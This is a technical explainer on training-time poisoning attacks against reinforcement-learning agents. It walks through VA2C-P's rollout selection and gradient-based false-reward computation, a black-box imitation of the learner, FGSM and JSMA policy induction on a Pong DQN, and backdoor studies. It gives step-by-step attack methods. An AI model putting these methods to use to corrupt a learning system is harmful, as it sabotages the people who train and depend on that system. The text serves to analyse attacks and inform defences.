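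The quadratic term covers the error from assuming that the poisoned policy visits the same states as the clean one. The linear term covers the loss from choosing different actions in those states. A policy's advantages average to zero over its own actions, so only the shift in probabilities matters, and a shift of δ can reduce the expected advantage in a state by at most 2δ times the largest advantage there.

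The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. With δ = 0.01, the quadratic term is 3.96 times the largest advantage and the linear term is at most 2 times, for a total of at most 5.96. The paper's appendix gives the full bound, but the summary in the main text gives only the quadratic term. The omission matters most for small changes, because at this discount factor the linear term is larger when δ is below about 0.005. With δ = 0.001, the quadratic term is only 0.04 times the largest advantage, but the full bound is 0.24 times.

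This result is more useful to a defender than to an attacker, because it limits the damage from weak poison but doesn't guarantee any damage from strong poison. A large discrepancy doesn't lower the learner's return if the policy switches between two equally good actions, and it can raise the return if the new action is better. Sun and colleagues claim only that a higher discrepancy could cause a larger drop if the largest advantage doesn't change drastically during training.

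The bound is also loose. In CartPole, where each step earns 1, the discounted return can't exceed 100, so with δ = 0.01 the bound rules nothing out once the largest advantage exceeds about 17. The bound also doesn't apply directly to the average discrepancy that the algorithm measures, because it depends on the maximum discrepancy. Suppose the poison changes the policy by 0.8 in one of a rollout's 80 states and doesn't change it in the others. The average is 0.01, but the maximum is 0.8, which makes the bound more than 25,000 times the largest advantage.

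### Does the timing help?

The evidence for the selection rule is therefore experimental. Sun and colleagues attacked four learners: vanilla policy gradient (VPG), A2C, PPO and ACKTR, an actor-critic method that limits how far each update moves the policy. The tasks were CartPole, LunarLander, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. VPG and PPO trained for 1,000 episodes and updated after each one. A2C and ACKTR trained for 80,000 steps with 80 steps per rollout, so they also made 1,000 updates. Each result is an average over 10 random seeds.

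Besides unpoisoned training, they compared three attackers with the same budgets:

| Attacker | Which rollouts | Which changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | random | arbitrary direction |
| AC-P | random | computed poison |
| VA2C-P | chosen by the quantile rule | computed poison |

AC-P (Adversarial Critic Poison) lowered the learner's reward more than random poisoning did, so computing the poison makes the attack stronger. VA2C-P lowered it further in almost all cases. Because VA2C-P differs from AC-P only in when it poisons, its improvement over AC-P comes from the choice of rollouts. Sun and colleagues report the results as curves, without a table of final scores, so the size of that improvement is hard to state precisely. The comparison covers attacks on states and actions as well as rewards.

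Random poisoning often had little effect. In Sun and colleagues' demonstration videos of A2C in Hopper, where a one-legged robot must hop forward, it had almost no visible effect, while VA2C-P with the same budget stopped the robot from hopping forward. In one of the plotted cases, random poisoning even helped the learner, which they attribute mainly to the uncertainty of the environment. A false reward in an arbitrary direction can also favour a good action by chance. With only 10 runs per curve, chance may explain part of the difference.

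The ablation doesn't show why the chosen rollouts were better. The quantile rule might have selected the vulnerable updates, or it might have concentrated the poison in a phase of training when any poison does more harm. A baseline that always poisoned the first C rollouts would have helped separate these explanations, but none was included. Timing matters less as the budget grows, and when C equals K the two computed attacks are identical. Sun and colleagues' test on SAC, an off-policy learner, used C = K, so it provides evidence that the poison works but doesn't test the selection rule.

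### Choosing from a fixed dataset

Selection is easier in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a stored dataset and the attacker can rank every step before training starts. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) ranks steps by their temporal-difference error, the gap between a step's current value estimate and its training target. When a value network trains on squared error, a step's influence on the parameters is proportional to this gap. The paper treats the other factors in that influence as roughly constant.

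In Walker2d, an agent trained with the offline algorithm CQL scored 3,718 on clean data. Computed perturbations on randomly chosen steps cut the score to 2,129, and perturbations on the steps with the largest errors cut it to 929. Across four algorithms and seven attack settings, targeting high-error steps did more damage than random selection in 25 of 28 cases. The three exceptions all involved IQL, another offline algorithm, which was also the hardest to damage. The results are averages over five seeds.

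These attacks were untargeted and could change the stored states, so the figures don't carry over directly to reward poisoning. But they support the idea that the choice of rollouts can matter as much as the direction of the poison.

### Cheaper signals for when to attack

Later attackers have looked for signals that don't require simulating the learner's updates. In *When Critics Disagree*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) use the disagreement between the two critics of a SAC agent. These critics are value networks, and SAC relies on the lower of their estimates because a single critic tends to overestimate. They reason that if the critics disagree strongly about the current state and action, the learner is uncertain there and a false reward should have more influence.

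The attacker keeps the last 200 gaps between the critics' estimates. When a new gap is above the 75th percentile of these, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from that step's reward with probability p. If the gaps are fairly steady over time, a quarter of the steps exceed this threshold, so p = 0.5 alters about 12.5% of all rewards.

Like VA2C-P, this attack uses a quantile threshold, but it computes the quantile over a moving window, so the threshold follows drift faster than one based on VA2C-P's full history. It also works one step at a time, without waiting for a whole rollout. However, it doesn't limit total poisoning to a fixed budget, and the attacker must be able to read both critics' outputs.

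Tashman and Cherkaoui tested the attack on one simulated wireless task with 10 seeds. An unlicensed transmitter shares a radio band with licensed users and sends its signal through a panel of small reflectors. The agent controls the transmission power and the reflectors, and its reward is the data rate. The attack reduced the rate more than a periodic attack that altered every second reward, even though it probably altered far fewer rewards. It also did more damage than an attack triggered by exploration, which acts mostly early in training, when the policy is most random.

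They did not compare it with an attack that alters the same share of rewards at random steps, the counterpart of AC-P here, so it is unclear how much watching the critics helps. SAC's replay buffer, which holds 20,000 steps here, also weakens the argument about timing, since the learner may use a poisoned reward long after the disagreement has passed.

In a second wireless study, *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026), the attacker acts only when the agent's recent rewards are above a threshold. It then either reverses the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1, so that good actions look bad or only slightly good. Raising the threshold gave the agent a higher data rate because the attacker intervened less often. At a threshold of 1.8, shrinking the rewards did more damage than reversing them.

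A fixed threshold requires the attacker to know what counts as a good reward in the task. It may also limit the damage, since an agent that falls below the threshold receives true rewards again and can start to recover.

Both wireless attacks aim only to lower performance and penalise whatever the agent is doing at the chosen moment, without steering it towards any particular action. VA2C-P can also apply its selection rule to a target policy. BadRL, a backdoor attack on Atari agents, likewise concentrates its poison on critical states.

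## How is the poison for a chosen rollout computed?

To find the false rewards for a rollout, the attacker in VA2C-P repeatedly changes the rewards a little, simulates the learner's update, and examines the resulting policy.

### The one-step problem

Let π_k be the policy that produced rollout k, r_k the rollout's n true rewards, and f the learner's algorithm. For each rollout, the attacker of Sun and colleagues solves

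$$\min_{\check r_k}\; L_A(\check\pi_{k+1}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \check\pi_{k+1} = f(\pi_k, \check r_k), \qquad \lVert \check r_k - r_k\rVert \le \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

This is the full problem with everything after the next update removed. It is still a *bilevel* problem, because f is the learner's attempt to maximise its objective on the rewards it receives. The factor √n comes from the definition of per-rollout power.

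In a targeted attack, the loss L_A is the distance to the target policy π†. Sun and colleagues suggest the average mismatch for deterministic policies and, for policies that give probabilities, the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the target is always to take the second of two actions, the KL divergence of the learner's policy from the target is −ln π(2). It is 0.97 when the learner takes the second action 38% of the time and 0.48 when it takes it 62% of the time. A mismatch count would probably be harder to search with, since a tiny change in a reward rarely changes a deterministic policy's action. For either measure, the attacker needs only the target policy and the states in the rollout to compute the distance.

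The untargeted loss, the true return η, is harder to compute because the updated policy hasn't acted yet.

### Estimating the return of a policy that hasn't acted

The attacker estimates the new policy's return from the rollout it already has, which came from the old policy. The technique is *importance sampling*. It gives more weight to trajectories that the new policy would produce more often, and less weight to the others:

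$$\eta(\check\pi_{k+1}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau} \frac{\check\pi_{k+1}(\tau)}{\pi_k(\tau)}\; r(\tau)$$

Here τ is one of the N trajectories in the rollout, r(τ) is its true total reward, and the fraction compares how likely the two policies are to produce it. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. This leaves only action probabilities, which a white-box attacker can compute without knowing the dynamics.

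The product causes trouble on long trajectories. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each action in an 80-step trajectory, the weight is 1.1^80, or about 2,000. If it is 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.0002. One trajectory can then decide the whole estimate. Sun and colleagues therefore have the attacker train a value network V_ω of its own, the *adversarial critic*, and use the estimate

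$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \frac{\check\pi_{k+1}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)}\,\big(G_t - V_\omega(s_t)\big)$$

Each step now has its own ratio, and the critic's prediction is subtracted from the return G_t. The result estimates how much better or worse the new policy is than the old one. This estimate assumes that both policies visit the same states, which is approximately true when the update is small.

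If the two actions in the single-state example give rewards of 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, and the probability of the first action rises from 50% under the old policy to 60% under the new one, the true gain is 0.1. The rollout happens to contain seven first actions and three second actions, with ratios of 1.2 and 0.8. Without a critic, the new policy's estimated return is 11.64 and the rollout average is 10.7, so the estimated gain is 0.94. With a critic that has learned the average of 10.7, the advantages are 0.3 and −0.7, and the estimated gain is 0.084.

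The attacker fits its own critic to the true rewards before altering anything. The learner's critic would be a poor substitute because it has trained on any false rewards the attacker sent earlier, and vanilla policy gradient (VPG) has no critic. The estimate also uses the true returns G_t. The false rewards affect it only through the simulated update that produces the new policy. If the attacker also used them in the returns, it would be measuring how well the learner does at the false task.

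The algorithm fits the critic to the same rollout that the attacker then evaluates. If the critic memorised all 80 returns, every advantage would be zero and the attacker would have nothing to minimise. Carrying the critic over from one rollout to the next and fitting it only loosely each time should avoid this.

### Following the gradient back to the rewards

Against a Q-table, the attacker could solve one equation for the change it needed. Against a network, it uses *projected gradient descent*. Starting from the true rewards, each pass works as follows:

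1. Calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each reward.
2. Move every reward a step in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. If the total change now exceeds the power limit, shrink all the changes by the same factor until it fits.

The search stops when the loss no longer improves, or after a maximum number of passes J.

The first step uses the chain rule. The rewards affect the loss only through the learner's new parameters, θ_{k+1}, so

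$$\frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \check r} = \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \theta_{k+1}}\;\frac{\partial \theta_{k+1}}{\partial \check r}$$

The first factor is an ordinary gradient through the policy network. For VPG, the second factor also has an exact formula. Its update adds up ∇ log π(a_j | s_j) G_j over the steps j of an episode, and the reward at step t is part of the return of every step up to t, discounted by the distance between them. Differentiating the update with respect to that reward gives

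$$\frac{\partial \theta_{k+1}}{\partial \check r_t} = \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{t} \gamma^{\,t-j}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_j\mid s_j)$$

Changing the first reward of an episode affects only how strongly the learner reinforces the first action, whereas changing the 80th affects how strongly it reinforces each of the first 80 actions. Late rewards therefore tend to give the attacker more influence per unit of change, unless the contributions of different actions cancel out.

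In the single-state example, the actions again give rewards of 1 and 0, the policy is 50/50, and the rollout contains five of each action. With a step size of 1 and an update averaged over the ten steps, the clean update would raise the probability of the first action to 62%. A small increase in any one first-action reward raises the new policy's true return by 0.0235 per unit, and a small increase in any one second-action reward lowers it at the same rate. If the attacker's step size is 50, the first pass lowers each first-action reward by 1.18 and raises each second-action reward by 1.18. With a power of 1, the projection shrinks every change to 1. The learner then receives rewards of 0 for the first action and 1 for the second, and the probability of the first action falls to 38%. The next pass changes the rewards in the same direction, but the projection returns them to the same values,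 so the search ends.

Subtracting 2 from the five first-action rewards would also have given 38%, with the same total absolute change of 10, but the power would have been 1.41 instead of 1. Under a root-mean-square limit, an attacker can achieve more by spreading the change over every reward that has any influence, so VA2C-P's poison tends to be many small changes, while an attack that only penalises non-target actions leaves the other rewards untouched.

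### Learners without an exact formula

PPO's update is the result of several rounds of optimisation on the same rollout, and it's difficult to write down how the final parameters depend on one reward. Sun and colleagues approximate the derivative by trial, with a method from earlier work on poisoning neural networks in supervised learning. The attacker adds a small amount Δ to one reward, simulates the whole update again, and divides the change in the loss by Δ:

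$$\frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \check r_t} \approx \frac{L_A\big(f(\pi_k,\, \check r + \Delta e_t)\big) - L_A\big(f(\pi_k,\, \check r)\big)}{\Delta}$$

Here e_t is a vector with a 1 at step t and zeros elsewhere. The attacker then restores that reward and repeats the calculation for the next one. In the example above, adding 0.1 to one first-action reward raises the probability of the first action from 62.25% to 62.48%, and dividing the difference by 0.1 gives the same 0.0235.

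Each pass needs one simulated update for every reward in the rollout, plus one to evaluate the new set of rewards. For the 80-step rollouts that A2C and ACKTR collect, ten passes take about 800 simulated updates for one real update. Sun and colleagues don't give the maximum number of passes they used, so ten is only an illustration. Their PPO learners updated after every episode, so longer episodes meant longer rollouts. Episodes in the MuJoCo tasks normally can't exceed 1,000 steps.

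| Rollout | Simulated updates, ten passes | Over 1,000 real updates |
|---|---|---|
| 80 steps (A2C, ACKTR) | about 800 | about 0.8 million |
| 200-step episode (PPO) | about 2,000 | about 2 million |
| 1,000-step episode (PPO) | about 10,000 | about 10 million |

The last row is an upper limit for those tasks because an episode ends early if the robot falls over. None of these updates needs new experience from the environment. The policy networks are also small, with two layers of 64 units, and the attacker can run the trials within one pass in parallel. The same procedure would take much more computation for a large image-based network. Automatic differentiation through the learner's update could in principle replace the separate trials, but it would need a lot of memory because PPO takes many small steps.

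Randomness also complicates this method. PPO implementations usually shuffle the rollout into random mini-batches, so two simulated updates on identical rewards can give slightly different policies, and dividing by a small Δ magnifies the difference. The attacker can use the same shuffle in all its trials, but unless it can predict the learner's shuffle, it tunes the poison to an update that differs from the learner's actual one.

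For a targeted attack, only the loss changes. The attacker measures how each reward affects the distance to the target policy and can compute the poison without the critic.

### An imitation of the learner

The computation described so far requires the learner's current parameters. In the black-box variant, the attacker instead uses the parameters of an *imitating policy*, a separate network that it updates after each rollout by running the learner's algorithm on the intercepted data. It searches for the poison against this policy and sends the result to the real learner.

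The imitation can differ from the learner because it starts from different random parameters and trains on actions chosen by the learner's policy instead of its own. Suppose the learner takes the first action 95% of the time, while the imitation takes it only 50% of the time. The rollout contains ten first actions, each with a reward of 1, and the attacker subtracts 1 from each reward. All the rewards are then zero, so neither policy changes. On the imitation, the poison looks very effective, because a clean update would have raised the probability of the first action from 50% to 73%. But a clean update would have changed the learner's probability by less than half a percentage point, so the attacker overestimates both how strong its poison is and how vulnerable the rollout was. An imitation trained on the same data should usually follow the learner more closely than this, but the errors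 will tend to be largest where the two policies differ most.

Sun and colleagues report that the black-box attack did worse than the white-box one. They compare the two only in a plot, without giving numbers in the text, so it's hard to say how much of the attack's strength depends on knowing the parameters.

Sun and colleagues' general framework includes a "tapping" attacker who sees only the learner's data, but their black-box procedure still requires knowing the learner's algorithm. An attacker who imitated a PPO learner with A2C would optimise against the wrong update rule, and the procedure does not handle this case. Hyperparameters such as the step size also matter, because they determine how far a given change in reward moves the policy. Xu and colleagues' attacker doesn't try to predict the learner's update, so it doesn't need to imitate the learner.

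### The cost of looking only one update ahead

If the attacker can poison every rollout, one-step solutions provably always satisfy the constraints of the full problem. This is because the power limit applies to each rollout separately, so an early choice can never force a later one to break the limit.

The poison that minimizes the agent's return in the next episode may still be a bad choice over several episodes. For example, suppose an agent earns 4 per episode in one room, and a second room next door has no reward near the door but a large one further in. One poison drives the agent out of the first room, and its return falls to 2. It then explores, finds the large reward, and earns 10 in each of the next two episodes. Another poison teaches the agent to waste time in the first room, and its return is 3 in all three episodes. The one-step attacker prefers the first poison because 2 is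 less than 3, but over the three episodes the agent earns 22 instead of 9. The importance-sampling estimate can't predict this, because the rollout contains no data from the second room.

Sun and colleagues work out what must hold for the one-step solution to be the best one. For two updates, with θ₁ and θ₂ the parameters after each and ř₁ the first set of false rewards, the condition is

$$\frac{\partial \eta(\theta_2)}{\partial \theta_2}\,\frac{\partial \theta_2}{\partial \theta_1}\,\frac{\partial \theta_1}{\partial \check r_1} \;=\; \zeta\;\frac{\partial \eta(\theta_1)}{\partial \theta_1}\,\frac{\partial \theta_1}{\partial \check r_1}$$

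for some number ζ. The right-hand side contains the effect of the first poison on the next return, and the left-hand side is its effect on the return after that, through the parameters that the learner carries over. The two gradients must be parallel. If they weren't, the attacker could adjust the first poison to do more harm later at almost no cost now.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it allows a negative ζ, where the poison lowers the next return but raises the later one. If ζ is below −1, the later gain outweighs the earlier loss and the attack leaves the agent better off overall, much as in the two-room example.

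For VPG, the attacker can check a past poison once the second rollout has arrived. Writing out the step size α, which Sun and colleagues omit, the test is whether

$$\big(I + \alpha\nabla^2\eta(\theta_1)\big)\,\nabla\eta(\theta_2) = \nabla\eta(\theta_1)$$

This is the case ζ = 1, applied to the parameters themselves, so it is stricter than the condition above. The matrix of second derivatives would have about 21 million entries for a CartPole policy with 4,610 parameters, but the attacker needs only its product with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a few gradients. In a real test the two gradients would never be exactly equal, since each is a noisy estimate from a single rollout. The attacker could at best measure the angle between them.

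Sun and colleagues suggest that such a check might help the attacker adjust later decisions, but it can't undo the earlier poison, and VA2C-P doesn't include it. The derivation assumes a deterministic environment, deterministic policies, and rewards that change smoothly with the policy's parameters. CartPole violates the smoothness assumption because a deterministic policy there switches abruptly between pushing left and pushing right. The analysis therefore shows when short-sightedness is harmless, but the case for VA2C-P on deep agents depends on the experiments.

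### Extending the attack to Soft Actor-Critic

SAC trains on random mini-batches from its replay buffer, so altering the newest steps doesn't determine what it learns from next. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the mini-batch as if it were the rollout. If the attacker can alter each mini-batch after the learner draws it but before the learner uses it, the search for false rewards works as before.

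In a test with a power of 0.6 and poison in every update, VA2C-P significantly reduced the reward that SAC earned. This is the strongest possible budget, and the attack also assumes unusually deep access. An attacker who intercepts messages between the environment and the learner never sees the mini-batches, which exist only inside the learner's training process. An attacker who can reach them could probably sabotage the agent in easier ways.

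The amount of computation also increases. With the common mini-batch size of 256, each pass takes more than 250 simulated updates, and SAC typically updates once per environment step. Changing any one reward may also have less effect. SAC trains its critics on the rewards and then uses the critics to update the policy, so a false reward can change the agent's behaviour only by distorting the critics.

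Sun and colleagues also mention an attacker who can't see which steps the learner samples but can write to the buffer, either altering stored steps or inserting new ones. They report no experiment on this attack. The attacker would have to choose its changes without knowing which other steps would share a mini-batch with them, so it could no longer predict their effect by simulating the next update.

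The SAC attack of Tashman and Cherkaoui avoids the mini-batches. Instead of simulating hundreds of updates, it subtracts one critic's output from the other's. But the attacker uses this gap only to decide when to act, and the attack does not calculate which reward changes would do the most harm.

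## What changes when observations or actions are perturbed instead of rewards?

An attacker who can't alter the rewards can still alter what the agent sees or the actions in its training data. The rewards stay correct, but the agent attributes them to the wrong situation or action.

### The policy induction attack

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked a DQN that was learning to play Pong. Their attacker can change the pixels of the game's frames but not the score. It knows the type of input, the reward function, and roughly how often the DQN refreshes its *target network*, a periodic copy of the main network that supplies the max Q(s′, a′) in the training target. It doesn't know the DQN's architecture or parameters.

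The attack relies on *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong output. One simple way to make them is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\check s = s + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s\, \text{score}(s, a^\dagger)\big)$$

Here a† is the target action, and the attack moves every input number by ε in whichever direction raises that action's score. The Pong input is a stack of four greyscale frames of 80 by 80 pixels, or 25,600 numbers. Suppose raising a pixel by one unit raises the score by 0.01 for some pixels and lowers it by 0.01 for others. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the helpful direction then raises the score by 25,600 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2.56. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.016.

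Behzadan and Munir also tried the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which changes the pixels with the most influence on the chosen action. Before the victim starts training, the attacker trains a DQN on a reward function of its own to get the target policy. It also sets up a replica of the victim's DQN with random parameters. At every step it then does the following:

1. Observe the state, action, reward and next state.
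2. Look up the target action for the next state.
3. Use the replica to compute a perturbation that gives this action the highest value.
4. Train the replica on the step with the perturbed next state.
5. Pass the perturbed state to the victim.

The attacker has to finish altering a frame before the victim sees it, either by working faster than the victim samples frames (eight per second in the experiment) or by delaying the frames. The victim uses the false frame both to choose its next action and to compute the training target for the previous step.

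In a preliminary test, they drew 100 pairs of consecutive states from the DQN's memory at intervals during training, and tried to make the network choose a randomly selected action other than its best one. JSMA always succeeded. With a fixed perturbation size, FGSM's success rate fell by about one percent per 100,000 observations. More than 70% of the perturbations from both methods also affected a second network trained on the same stored experience, so an attacker can work from a replica.

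In the final experiment, the attacker's reward was the negative of the game score, so the target policy was to lose. This experiment used JSMA, although Sun and colleagues later describe the attack as based on FGSM. The victim's reward quickly fell below that of an unattacked agent, and the victim kept losing throughout the experiment.

These results are better evidence that the attack disrupted the victim than that it taught the victim the target policy. An agent that learns nothing also loses at Pong, and the unattacked DQN needed about 1.5 million steps to win 51% of the time. Behzadan and Munir report reward curves but not how often the victim took the target action. They also don't test the victim on clean frames afterwards, so the perturbations may have been fooling the network frame by frame, as a test-time attack would.

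Perturbing every frame is also demanding. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) instead assumes an attacker who perturbs each training observation only with some probability.

### Why the method failed against policy-gradient learners

Sun and colleagues adapted the attack as a baseline for VA2C-P and strengthened it by letting the attacker compute the FGSM perturbation from the learner's own policy network instead of a replica. In CartPole and LunarLander, with "always go right" as the target, FGSM usually failed to make the learner choose the target action, even with much more power than VA2C-P used. VA2C-P succeeded whether it altered states, actions or rewards.

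They attribute the failure mainly to the randomness of the learner's policy. If a perturbation raises the target action's value in a DQN from 0.90 to 1.01 while the other action stays at 1.00, the DQN switches to the target action except when it explores at random. A policy-gradient agent samples its action from the network's probabilities, so if the perturbation raises the target action's probability to 0.51, the agent still takes another action 49% of the time.

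This explains weak perturbations better than strong ones. FGSM moves every input by a fixed amount and doesn't stop once the target action is ahead, so more power should often push the probability well past 0.51. Two other factors probably contributed:

- **Few inputs.** CartPole's state has four numbers and LunarLander's has eight, so there are few small changes to add up. With the sensitivities from the Pong example, four changes of 0.01 would raise the score by 0.0004 instead of 2.56.
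- **True rewards.** If the perturbation makes a CartPole agent push right at the wrong moment, the pole falls sooner. An actor-critic learner then computes a low advantage for that push and makes it less likely. FGSM considers only the current policy and ignores the update that follows.

The comparison didn't include a DQN, which also learns from the true rewards, so it can't show how much of the failure came from the random choice of actions.

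### How VA2C-P alters states and actions

VA2C-P searches for false states or actions in much the same way as it does for false rewards. The agent has already finished the rollout, so the changes can't affect its actions during that rollout, only how the learner updates the policy afterward.

Suppose the pole in CartPole leans left, the agent pushes left, and a high return follows. If the attacker changes the recorded state so that the pole leans right, the update makes the agent more likely to push left when the pole leans right, which knocks it over. An attacker with limited power may not be able to change one state that much, but smaller changes across a rollout can move the network's parameters in a similar direction.

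Changing actions can be just as effective. In the two-action example with rewards of 1 and 0, a 50/50 policy might produce a rollout with five of each action. If the attacker relabels three instances of the first action as the second, the second action appears to have earned their rewards. The gradient for its preference changes from −0.25 to +0.05, so the learner moves towards the worse action even though the rewards are unchanged.

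Sun and colleagues give a detailed algorithm only for perturbing rewards. Perturbing states would take more computation if the attacker estimated each derivative by trying small changes, since an 80-step rollout in HalfCheetah contains 80 rewards but 1,360 state values. Discrete actions can't be changed by small amounts, so the attacker would need some way of choosing which ones to flip.

### Measuring the size of a change

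For states, Sun and colleagues add up the Euclidean distances between the true and false states and divide by the square root of the number of steps n:

$$U = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert s_t - \check s_t \rVert_2$$

The same formula applies to continuous actions, with actions in place of states. For discrete actions, each distance is 1 if the attacker changed the action and 0 otherwise.

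The formula for discrete actions doesn't match their own example, in which a power of 0.1 lets the attacker flip up to 10% of the actions in a CartPole rollout. In a rollout of 80 steps, that would be eight flips:

| Measure of the change | Flips allowed at power 0.1 | Power needed for 8 flips |
|---|---|---|
| flips / √80, as stated | 0 | 0.89 |
| flips / 80 | 8 | 0.10 |
| √(flips / 80), by analogy with rewards | 0 | 0.32 |

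Only dividing by the rollout length fits the example. The state formula probably contains the same slip, because a footnote in the paper suggests measuring the average distance between true and false states. The reward formula, a root-mean-square change, doesn't have this problem.

Whether the sum is divided by n or √n matters to anyone repeating the experiments. Moving every state in an 80-step rollout by 0.1 gives a power of 0.1 with n and 0.89 with √n. Under the stated formula, which uses √n, the average change allowed per step also shrinks as rollouts get longer.

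Attacks of equal power on rewards, actions and states aren't directly comparable, because power is measured differently for each. A power of 0.1 is a change in reward units for rewards, a share of the steps for discrete actions, and a distance in mixed units for states. In CartPole, changing the pole's angle by 0.1 radians is almost half the angle at which the episode ends (about 0.21 radians), but changing the cart's position by 0.1 is only about 4% of the distance from the center to the edge of the track.

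### Recorded and executed actions

An attacker can change an action in the learner's records, or change what happens when the agent acts. Sun and colleagues illustrate the second attack with a self-driving car that steers 90 degrees to the left but turns 100 degrees because someone adds force to the wheel.

They argue that changing the recorded action has the same effect as changing the action the environment carries out. Suppose the learner takes action 1 and gets reward r₁ and next state s₁, but the attacker changes the record to action 2. The learner's data now show action 2 leading to r₁ and s₁. The data would be identical if the learner had chosen action 2 and the attacker had made the environment carry out action 1. The argument requires a policy that gives every action some probability.

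However, the two attacks differ in how often they can create this false step. If the policy chooses action 1 on 95% of steps and action 2 on the rest, an attacker who edits the records can create it on 95% of steps, but an attacker who interferes with execution can do so only on the 5% where the learner chooses action 2.

Execution attacks are harder to detect than edited records, which Sun and colleagues consider trivial to defend against because a learner can compare its records with the actions it chose. But an execution attacker has to interfere before the environment responds, whereas VA2C-P chooses its poison after seeing the whole rollout. The equivalence therefore doesn't show that an attacker could carry out VA2C-P's action poisoning through execution.

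### Choosing the most vulnerable channel

If the attacker can falsify states, actions and rewards, VA2C-P can run as a *hybrid* attack. For each rollout, the attacker tests a false version of each, within separate power limits, and picks the one to which the learner's update is most vulnerable.

In the two-action example, the best channel changes during training. Suppose the attacker may alter rewards with a power of 2 or relabel four of the ten actions, and the policy discrepancy is the change in the probability of the first action:

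| Policy before the update | Actions in the rollout | Discrepancy, false rewards | Discrepancy, false actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% first action | five of each | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 95% first action | ten first | 0.01 | 0.05 |

False rewards work better at the start of training. Later, when the learner almost always takes the first action, relabelling a step's action has more effect because the step then looks like a rare action that earned a reward.

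Sun and colleagues report that the hybrid attack could significantly outperform an attack on any single channel, but they show this only in one plot, without giving numbers in the text. The attacker needs about three times as much computation per rollout because it searches for a poison in every channel. The gain presumably also depends on the three power limits, since a generous limit on one channel would lead the attacker to choose that channel almost every time.

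### What each channel exploits

False rewards change which policy is best according to the learner's data, and the attack can get easier as the learner adopts that policy. In experiments by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, the attacker needed smaller reward changes in later episodes in environments their theory classes as attackable, as the learner's network parameters moved closer to those of the target policy. In environments classed as robust, the changes stayed large. This limit on the attack comes from the environment and doesn't depend on the network's sensitivity.

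FGSM and JSMA exploit the network's sensitivity to its input, so they would not work on a tabular agent, for which a changed state is just a different row in the table. Because the rewards remain true, the agent may learn to cope with the perturbations, and researchers also use perturbed training as a defence. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fine-tunes a trained SAC agent in HalfCheetah under observation attacks, using a variant of FGSM, to make it more robust.

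Altering the states a learner observes can also mislead it without exploiting any weakness in the network. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) proposes an attacker that randomly shuffles the state labels before training and keeps the same shuffle throughout, so the learner sees a consistent environment with the wrong transition rule. For large or continuous state spaces, the attacker adds a random offset to every observation and keeps it fixed within an episode.

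If the shuffle stayed in place after training, the agent would perform normally, since its policy would match the shuffled labels. The harm comes when the attacker removes the shuffle and the agent sees the true states. The randomness matters because a learner that knew of a fixed, predictable change could reverse it.

The example problem has three states, three actions and two equally likely transition rules. The attacker shows the learner either rule with probability one half, whichever is true, so the learner cannot learn which is true. The best policy under this uncertainty earns about 44% less value than the best policy for a learner that knows the true rule. This figure comes from a planning calculation on a tiny problem, and the proof behind the attack assumes a learner that builds a model of the environment, which DQN and PPO do not do. The attack is also untargeted.

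Other recent work assumes that the attacker can alter only some of the learner's data. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) studies attacks on mobile robots in which the attacker can alter a small share of the camera images, but not the rewards or other sensors such as LiDAR. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), the agent learns by copying recorded demonstrations, so there are no rewards to poison. The attacker adds a small patch to images paired with one chosen action and leaves the recorded actions unchanged. Poisoning only about 2.3% of the data this way created a strong backdoor.

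Attackers who can reach several channels often combine them. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) compares five training-time backdoor attacks on reinforcement learners, four of which change both states and rewards. The altered state contains the trigger, and the false reward trains the agent how to respond to it. VA2C-P's hybrid attack instead uses only one channel in each rollout.

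## Can the attack work without knowing the environment or the learning algorithm?

Attacks have worked without knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm in most of the simulated tasks where researchers have tried them. VA2C-P imitates the learner because it has to predict the next update. A black-box attacker predicts only the final result of training, since a competent learner should settle on behaviour that earns a high reward, whatever its algorithm. The attacker therefore chooses which behaviour should earn the most reward and doesn't need to know how the learner works. Setting the size of the false rewards is harder, because the attacker can't calculate how large they must be without knowing the environment.

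### One false reward function throughout training

In an adversarial MDP attack, the attacker chooses a false reward function R̂ before training and keeps it fixed. When the agent takes action a in state s and the environment returns the reward r, the attacker adds R̂(s, a) − r, so the learner receives R̂(s, a). The attacker doesn't need to know the true reward function, because it can define R̂ as the true reward minus a penalty and subtract that penalty from each reward the environment returns.

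Keeping the function fixed makes the learner's behaviour easier to predict, but the attacker can't lead the learner to a rarely visited state and then switch to different rewards, as it can in the Fast Adaptive Attack.

### What the attacker assumes about the learner

Xu and colleagues write down what they expect of an efficient learner. After T steps in any environment with unchanging rules, the following should hold with probability at least 1 − p:

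$$V(\pi_0) \ge V^* - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(a_t, \pi^*(s_t)\big) \le \delta$$

Here π₀ is the best policy the learner found, V* is the return of the best possible policy π*, and d is the distance between actions used to define the mismatch. The assumption requires ε, δ and p to be much smaller than 1. This can't be literal for ε in HalfCheetah, where returns reach about 12,000, so ε presumably has to be small compared with the returns.

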